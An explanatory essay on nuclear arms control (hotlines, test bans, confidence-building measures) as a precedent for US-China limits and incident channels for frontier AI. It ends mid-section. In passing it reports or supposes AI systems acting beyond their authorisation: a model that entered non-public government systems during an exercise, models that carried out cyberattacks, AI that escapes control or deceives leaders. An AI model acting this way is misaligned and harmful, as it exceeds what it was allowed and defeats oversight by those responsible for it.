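# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for containing AI races

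## The argument from the nuclear record

In the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It began in earnest in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and ended the monopoly the United States had held since 1945. In an arms race, each rival builds up because the other does, and neither ends up safer. Both countries went on to build hydrogen bombs, which were far more powerful, put them on missiles that could cross the world in half an hour, and accumulated tens of thousands of warheads. By then each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which strategists call mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction.

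The same two governments also practised arms control, which means agreeing to limit the testing, number, type, spread or use of weapons. They stopped testing in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and long-range launchers, and sponsored a treaty under which most other countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. For much of this they relied on verification, the methods each party uses to check that the others keep an agreement. A state could use its own satellites, radars and sensors (its "national technical means"), or the parties could allow on-site inspections by each other or an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civil nuclear material through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to reveal any diversion to weapons. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

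### Two AI races

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A developer makes such a system in a training run, a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips that adjusts the numbers inside a model until it handles its training data well. Engineers measure the computing power, or "compute", in operations or in chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and more compute. Whoever has the most chips therefore has an advantage, and chips, unlike ideas, are objects that somebody must manufacture, ship and power. So one possible limit is a compute cap, an agreed ceiling on the compute in a training run.

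In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and another between the United States and China, and finds no meaningful regulation of either. Firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and called for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agrees that development needs to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

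It is harder to tell how far states are racing each other. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Ferguson quotes a White House document of March 2026 on the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". China trails in advanced chips but generates more electricity and builds data centres faster. Yet Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not so far appear intent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human being. If they are right, the race between states is for now partly a belief held in Washington, though that belief can bring the race about.

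Scholars tend to avoid the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and only its military applications invite the comparison with weapons. In earlier arms races, anyone could tell who led by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, as the Washington think tank CEPA observes in *AI and Arms Races*, but AI has no equivalent count.

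### The argument in two versions

The inference from the nuclear race to the AI race has four steps.

1. Two hostile powers raced each other with a technology that could have destroyed both.
2. While still hostile, they agreed limits on that technology and built ways to check them.
3. No nuclear war followed.
4. Today's AI rivals can do the same.

The argument also needs two claims that the list leaves out. One is that the limits helped to keep the peace, since a peace that merely came after the treaties is little evidence of what treaties can do. The other is that AI resembles nuclear weapons in whatever respects made the limits possible. Most of the disagreement about the precedent concerns these two claims.

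People also draw conclusions of different strength from the same four steps. In the strong version, the danger of an AI race is an ordinary governance problem, and diplomacy will deal with it because the world has dealt with a similar one before. In the weak version, agreement is possible if governments pursue it urgently. The weak version needs little more than one case in which bitter enemies accepted binding limits. The strong version is a forecast, and a single case is a poor basis for a forecast. A person can consistently hold the weak version and still expect diplomacy to fail.

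Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, came close to the strong version in July 2023. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he wrote that the best reason to think people can manage the risks of AI is that "we have done it before". Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, reported that his examples were cars, which societies regulated with speed limits and licences, and nuclear weapons. Gates wrote that the nonproliferation regime had its faults but had "prevented the all-out nuclear war that my generation was so afraid of". He opposed a pause in AI development. He did not fully hold the strong version, however, because in the same essay, as extracted on the technology site Slashdot, he also asked governments to consider a global body for AI.

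Three years later Gates no longer held this position. He told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was a very high chance of a net negative outcome (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). He now wants an international organisation with elements of nuclear inspections and aviation regulation. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he does not expect one.

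Some other views that are calm about AI or admire the nuclear record can be mistaken for the strong version of the argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, but their precedents, as the journalist Derek Thompson summarises them, are electricity, the car and the internet. Their case does not rest on arms control, so a flaw in the nuclear precedent would not weaken it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits the world with preventing both the use and the spread of the deadliest weapons, but says policymakers can hope for only a fraction of that success with AI, which contradicts step four.

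Most people who cite the nuclear record make the weak version of the argument. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), argues that the logic of reciprocity that led Cold War rivals to reduce their arms can also reduce the unsafe elements of the AI race. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a more confident claim, calling nuclear policy a "satisfactory template". It starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1961 point that war is not a zero-sum game, so adversaries can both gain from the same agreement. But the paper is about military AI, and it presents the template as a reason for researchers to get to work.

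Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, argues that distrust between the United States and China need not prevent an agreement, because the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other and a system of checks still emerged. It proposes that Washington and Beijing limit new data-centre capacity, declare their largest sites, account for chips as the IAEA accounts for fissile material, and admit inspectors. However, the post conflates two records. The IAEA safeguards that have lasted half a century chiefly check civil material in countries that renounced nuclear weapons. They never covered the American and Soviet arsenals, which the two powers monitored by other means.

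A version of this thinking appears in proposals that American and Chinese security experts made in September 2026. The experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. AsiaOne reported the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

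Others reject even the weak version. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. The essay claims that American firms would obey the rules and Chinese firms would not, and that the Soviets cheated on nuclear arms control in the same way. This disputes step two, and the treaties' compliance record bears on it directly. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) raises a milder doubt, that slowing companies and countries down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties was.

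### What the weak version's own advocates concede

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), published in *Foreign Affairs*, is the fullest statement of the weak version by a practitioner of nuclear diplomacy. Henry Kissinger, who died that year, had helped to negotiate the first strategic arms treaties as Richard Nixon's adviser. His co-author, Graham Allison, is a Harvard political scientist.

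In this argument, Washington and Moscow slowly discovered that they shared interests. Each wanted to keep the bomb from other states and from rogue actors, and they could discuss that while they competed in everything else. Once neither could attack without bringing on its own destruction, each learned to limit itself and to persuade the other to hold back. Arms control, some of it tacit, was one pillar of a strategy for defeating the adversary by every means short of all-out war.

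More ambitious plans for nuclear control failed. In 1946 the United States proposed, through its envoy Bernard Baruch, that a UN authority should take over all atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison compare that plan to three proposals from 2023, for a six-month pause, for the abolition of AI and for a single global regulator. They expect all three to fail because leading states would have to subordinate their sovereignty. No great power, they write, has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Their precedent therefore supports limits on weapons that both sides already had, but offers little support for stopping a dangerous AI system before somebody builds it.

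They concede three differences between the technologies. First, governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI. Companies that weigh risks against rewards for themselves will give too little weight to national interests. Second, nuclear weapons required large infrastructure and were physical objects that an adversary could count, and constraints emerged where verification was feasible. AI is digital, its advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories, and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. Third, arms control took decades, and AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations.

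The contrast between digital AI and physical nuclear weapons is the most open to challenge. Training the most sophisticated models takes mass computing capacity, which consists of chips and buildings, and Kissinger and Allison themselves say that only two countries have it. The point about speed is harder to answer. The 1972 limits on missile defences and launchers came 27 years after Hiroshima, but Kissinger and Allison want restraints on AI in place before each society builds the technology into its security structure.

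Their remedies were modest for so large a danger: a conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi, an unofficial advisory group of scientists from both countries, an American national commission and, later, an agency comparable to the IAEA. They found it "difficult to be optimistic" that leaders would match their predecessors. There has been little progress since. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A summit that September ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for a communication line to handle AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

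Ferguson, writing in June 2026, takes up Kissinger's cause with more alarm. He wants a "new détente based on AI arms control", a reference to the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. In his reading, the Cold War arms race went to the brink over Cuba in 1962 and stabilised only with the negotiations of the following two decades. He proposes separate agreements for the race between AI companies and the race between the United States and China. The companies would bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two countries would set up a non-proliferation regime for models at the level of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic system so good at finding flaws in software that the company first gave it only to selected organisations.

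He also explains why each government might want this. China is behind, so it has reason to fear a pre-emptive American move. The Soviets, by contrast, would not discuss limits until they had caught up. The United States has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024 and cannot afford an uncontrolled race.

Two details in Ferguson's own paper weaken the case for the plan. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, whereas Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programs and other actors would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson thinks OpenAI may already have done so. A regime for Mythos-level models would have had to be in place almost immediately, or else cover a later, more capable generation.

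The other difficulty is Ferguson's choice of historical moment. He likens the present to 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, yet he asks the two countries to use their "duopoly". If the monopoly comparison is apt, the relevant precedent is the Baruch plan. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Beijing could easily take the same view of a ban on the spread of models that only American firms have built.

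### What the analogy is good for

Scholars still compare AI to nuclear weapons despite the many differences on record, and Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, examined how they use the comparison. Hatz ran keyword searches of two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for work in English, and kept studies that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose was to improve understanding of AI risk or governance. Hatz excluded studies that mentioned the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI. Works found through reference lists brought the final set to 43.

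They fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where scholars study the years around 1945. Ord found that Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, and he warns against plans that put off AI safety work in the belief that a leading team can keep its secrets. The second area is international security and strategy. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can raise the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

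The third area is international institutions and agreements, where the dominant idea is an "IAEA for AI". Most analyses stress how poorly the model fits software. Baker disagrees and thinks checks on an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checks on nuclear treaties if negotiators concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, which draws lessons from nuclear regulators, liability law and accident reporting. Its literature is the most optimistic of the four and has the least to do with rivalry between states.

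Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. Analysts can use nuclear concepts such as deterrence, stability and mutual vulnerability to describe exactly how an AI race would differ from a nuclear one. They can also draw warnings from the nuclear record, such as the failure of the Baruch plan. Finally, the comparison makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

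The finding is persuasive, but it supports the argument less than it may seem to. A vocabulary and a set of warnings are useful even if AI rivals never reach an agreement. Hatz also selected works that use the analogy to draw lessons, so the review can show how scholars use it but not whether the lessons are correct. Several of those scholars acknowledge the limits of reasoning from one case. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that there is only one nuclear history to learn from, and Ord notes that nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

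### Three explanations of the peace, and four questions

The absence of nuclear war has more than one possible explanation, and history cannot be rerun to test them. In 2023, Gates credited the treaties. If he was right, the natural course is to copy them for AI, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work in a world of three nuclear peers.

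The second explanation is mutual vulnerability. On this view, each side held back because it could not survive a war, and the treaties recorded this restraint rather than causing it. Kissinger and Allison combine the first two explanations, treating arms control as one of the strategies that the threat of mutual destruction forced on both sides. For AI, this raises the question of whether rivals can be vulnerable to each other in the same way. The third explanation, which Kissinger and Allison do not include, is luck. Some events could have led to nuclear use but did not, and if chance decided some of them, the long peace is weak evidence that anybody's policy was sound.

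These explanations can all be partly true. If luck was a large part of the reason nuclear war was avoided, the strong version of the argument fails. The weak version still holds, because treaties that only lowered the odds of war were worth having.

Asking the same questions about each agreement helps separate the explanations. The first is what the agreement limited. Nuclear agreements can limit tests, launchers or fissile material, while AI agreements could limit training runs, chips, data centres or particular military uses. The second is whether the other side could see that the limit held. Satellites can detect a missile silo but not a change to an algorithm.

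The governments that signed nuclear arms control treaties owned the warheads, while companies often owned civil reactors. Nuclear technology, like AI, is dual-use, meaning that it has civil and military uses, but frontier AI is already a commercial product.

In the nuclear race, each side chiefly feared the other. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in an AI race: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the systems. A government that fears only its rival has a motive for breakout, which means leaving or breaching an agreement to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. A government that fears losing control has a reason to keep the agreement even when it could win the race.

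## The Moscow–Washington hotline and crisis communication

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a message between the American and Soviet leaders could take most of a day to arrive. The United States had found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and its navy had blockaded the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end the crisis. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encipher and cable it in sections, and the last section reached Washington nearly twelve hours after the embassy received the letter. Before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with harsher terms.

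Messages from Washington to Moscow were also slow. The Soviet embassy gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that his staff could only pray the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). When Khrushchev decided on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he had the decision read out on the radio to save time.

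### The link of 1963

In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva that created a Direct Communications Link. It carried only written text, typed on teletype machines, although films later showed it as a red telephone. The main circuit was a cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Writing avoided the errors of hurried interpretation and gave leaders time to think before replying.

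Operators encrypted each message by combining every character with one from a random tape that they used only once. Nobody can break such a cipher as long as the tapes stay secret. The governments supplied tapes through their embassies and ran them on a commercial Norwegian machine, so neither had to reveal its own code systems. The link opened on 30 August 1963. Operators tested it every hour, and the first American test message was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet.

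Moscow and Washington first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, the opening day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote that his government would work for a ceasefire and asked Washington to press Israel to accept one. About twenty messages followed within a week. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft to help. Soviet ships were shadowing the carriers, and Moscow could have mistaken the launch for an attack on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin where the aircraft were going and why. Two days later Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel halted its advance into Syria. Johnson moved the fleet closer to the Syrian coast and replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. The ceasefire took hold that day.

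Later messages achieved less. In December 1971 Richard Nixon used the link to urge Moscow to restrain India in its war with Pakistan. In October 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that the two powers had sponsored. In the most alarming message of that crisis, Brezhnev hinted that he might send troops, but Dobrynin read it to Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone instead of the hotline. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the link to demand that Soviet forces leave Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, and they stayed for nine years.

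### Rules at sea and notices of launches

The two powers added similar measures, including a 1971 agreement that committed each to tell the other at once about an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon and to warn it of certain missile launches.

American and Soviet warship crews had harassed each other for years before the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement barred crews from simulating attacks on passing ships, launching objects towards them and shining searchlights at their bridges. It also set up a yearly meeting where naval officers went through each other's complaints. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has pointed to the agreement's success as a model for managing the risks between the United States and China.

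In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers keep a line open around the clock for routine traffic, such as notices of planned missile launches and the data that arms treaties require. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, observes that people often cite them as a model for a channel between adversaries. When Russia suspended its last strategic arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices.

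### Why such measures came first

Scholars call steps like the hotline confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines these as voluntary, non-binding measures that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate, so that tension or an accident is less likely to lead to war. The hotline needed two sets of machines and some cable, and neither side had to disclose secrets or give up weapons. It also needed almost no verification, because operators would know within the hour if the other end stopped working. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Limits on missile launchers, which had none of these advantages, took nine more years.

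A government can accept a measure like the hotline while still building weapons as fast as it can, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it will later agree to limits. The United States and the Soviet Union did go on to agree to limits, but fear from the Cuban Missile Crisis probably explains both the hotline and the limits. Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 but have never agreed to limit each other's nuclear forces.

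There is little evidence that the link changed the course of a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, puts the number of uses in the dozens. It quotes Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, who called the link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, when he was asking Congress to support improvements to it. Ruhl, who wants more hotlines, concedes that their effect is hard to assess, partly because governments keep most crisis messages secret.

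Of these messages, the *Liberty* one is the most likely to have mattered. It gave Moscow a fact it needed within minutes, which Soviet crews could check by watching where the aircraft went. The messages of 1971 and 1979 applied political pressure, which an ambassador could have done just as well. A link between capitals cannot help people who are out of touch with their own capital, such as the officers of the Soviet submarine that American destroyers harassed off Cuba in 1962. The agreement on incidents at sea did reach such people. Its effects were also easier to judge, because ships met often enough for both navies to notice whether harassment declined.

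### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China added a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, to their leaders' hotline in 2008. Elmgren and Koh review the performance of both lines in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank. American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan. China left the military line unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The military line also needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

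There is also evidence that direct contact between Washington and Beijing can help. Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military line in 2020 to reassure his Chinese counterpart when Beijing feared a surprise attack. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflict, says the hotlines and regular defence talks have contributed to stability between the two countries, though it considers them imperfectly implemented and says the two sides have unequal interests in reducing risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says Beijing typically prefers private, direct, bilateral contact when it is really worried about escalation.

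This evidence suggests that Beijing treats the hotlines as part of the wider diplomatic relationship and withholds them to show displeasure. The Soviet Union, by contrast, answered in 1979, even though its answer was a pretext. Beijing might also leave an AI hotline unanswered during a dispute, which would make it least dependable when relations were at their worst.

### The pledge on nuclear decisions

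In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi made the first joint US-Chinese statement on AI and nuclear weapons. They affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The idea came from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, this made the United States the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to officially promise to keep a "human in the loop". Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year, and American officials spent about two more years persuading China to match it. Speakers on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not rescinded the joint pledge.

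AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the pledge was easy to make because neither leader would ever have considered letting an AI system decide on a launch. Such a system would have no past nuclear exchanges to learn from, and an enemy could manipulate its data. Leaders also do not give away the gravest decision they could face. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch.

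The criticism is largely right, although it doesn't explain why China took so long to agree to something that required it to give up nothing. The pledge is also narrower than the 2022 American promise behind it, which covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The joint statement covers only the decision itself, so it leaves out AI in warning systems and in the advice that reaches a leader. *AI Frontiers* places the main danger close to these omitted areas, expecting AI to mislead leaders through error and deception, and to guide manoeuvring missiles that cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A joint rule about warning systems would have restricted things that both militaries may want to do.

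### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held one formal dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for more than two years, a gap that Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, called remarkable. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides agreed to resume talks. Elmgren and Koh report that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would soon begin discussing a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By July officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

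At a meeting in New York that month between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The protocol on non-state actors was not on the list.

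Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the steps could stop problems from escalating. Neither government accepted any limit on what it or its companies may build. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification and concludes that they are not arms control.

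Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 pledge, because militaries most want AI for conventional war. But only the American side announced this. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should prevent the risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither "major" nor the degree of human involvement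 is defined. In the same week, the American government tightened China's access to advanced chips.

### A hotline in an AI emergency

By mid-November, public statements had not settled how the incident channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing on who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one government could misread a technical event as an attack.

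Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. They would have the State Department run the American end of a channel with China, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models under agreements with the leading developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. They prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels disrupt military contacts first. Officials would use the channel regularly between emergencies, and they would exchange only technical facts, with no arguments about blame.

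A government can report only the incidents it knows about. In the Cold War, its own officers would tell it about an accident. With frontier AI, the first person to see a problem is likely to be a company engineer with no line to their own government, let alone a foreign one. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though it found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, links the planned US–China channel for AI incidents to a series of cyberattacks that American models carried out on systems in the United States and Mexico, and says the developers found out only after some delay. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting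 remains underdeveloped inside both countries, but they would still build the channel because waiting for better reporting could take too long.

A government that knows an AI model has escaped control may still keep quiet, because reporting it would reveal both what the model can do and how poorly its owner guards it. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. A misbehaving AI system may be harder for other countries to detect.

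The recipient also has to believe the message. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, but an alert is most valuable when the victim cannot tell an accident from an attack, and an attacker would also claim that its attack was an accident. Soviet crews could check Johnson's message about the *Liberty* by watching the sky, but Chinese officials could not easily confirm that an American model had acted without orders unless the developer shared its records.

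A hotline therefore suits some emergencies better than others. In one of Ruhl's examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm over the South China Sea, and the American military tells the Chinese that whatever the drone does is unintended. The caller owns the drone and knows quickly that something is wrong, and the other side can see whether more drones follow. In his other example, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is accumulating money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Beijing could call Washington within minutes, but neither government would directly control the laboratory, and the call itself would not stop the system.

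For the harder cases, advance preparation matters more than a fast hotline. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose standing talks modelled on the regular meetings between the American and Chinese militaries about encounters at sea. Officials and industry representatives would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely and review incidents afterwards. Like the yearly naval meetings under the 1972 agreement, these talks would let each side learn how the other behaves before a crisis occurs. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that security experts have also proposed a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and a requirement for human control over consequential cyberattacks.

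Ruhl would go further and have each country notify the other of its major training runs, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of missile launches. This would be the first of these measures to disclose something the rival wants to know. Each government would first have to learn of the runs in its own country. When Ruhl wrote, an American executive order required companies to report them, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

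## The nuclear test bans and limits on AI training

The first limits the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on their weapons programmes were on testing, and the test bans are the closest nuclear precedent for a cap on AI training runs. A nuclear test and a training run are both the expensive step in which developers find out whether a design works, although a training run also produces the finished system.

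### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Fear of fallout, the radioactive dust thrown up by a nuclear explosion, put a test ban on the agenda. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat more than 100 kilometres away.

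In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, without a treaty or inspections, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban.

The pause lasted nearly three years. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a test series it had evidently spent months preparing. The series included the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume in the atmosphere. This breakout gave the Soviet Union a head start of nearly eight months in atmospheric testing.

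### Telling a test from an earthquake

An underground explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does, but it produces a different pattern of waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every seismic station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first while others record a pull. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong fast waves through the earth's interior, the earthquake also produces stronger waves along the surface. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

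Air sampling can show that an explosion was nuclear. Fission creates radioactive isotopes that hardly occur in nature, and in September 1949 American aircraft collected some of them on paper filters, which is how the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb. After an underground test, radioactive xenon can seep out through the rock for weeks. From October 1963, American Vela satellites monitored for X-rays and gamma rays from explosions in space. Later satellites monitored for the double flash of an explosion in the air, whose light dims briefly while the shock wave hides the fireball.

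At the end of the 1950s, these methods worked well everywhere except underground. American tests in Nevada in late 1958 gave weaker signals than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for small tests. American physicists also calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could reduce its signal by a factor of hundreds.

### The quarrel over inspections and the 1963 ban

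The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded inspection as a cover for spying. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed yearly quota of inspections. The Americans asked for about 20 a year, and the Soviets offered three. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev renewed his offer of two or three, believing that American negotiators had said this would be enough. The Americans denied it and lowered their request to seven, but neither government would go further.

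In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. In less than two weeks they agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments and no inspector had to enter anyone's territory. The exception also suited the weapons laboratories, which wanted to keep testing, and Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs partly by promising them a vigorous underground programme.

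By the usual count, the three countries that negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty carried out about 540 nuclear tests through 1962 and about 1,250 from 1963 on. Their combined average rose from about 31 tests a year to about 42. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty worked as a public health measure. Radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere, which the tests had nearly doubled, peaked at about the time of the treaty and then declined. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, because the laboratories could develop almost any new warhead with underground tests. It banned the tests that harmed bystanders and that outsiders could see, which were also the ones the two powers could most easily do without.

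### The threshold of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, but they did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

Even a numerical limit led to a dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. The Americans estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada. The hard rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries those waves better, so the same bomb looked bigger there. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the accusation became much less credible.

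### The comprehensive ban and its position in 2026

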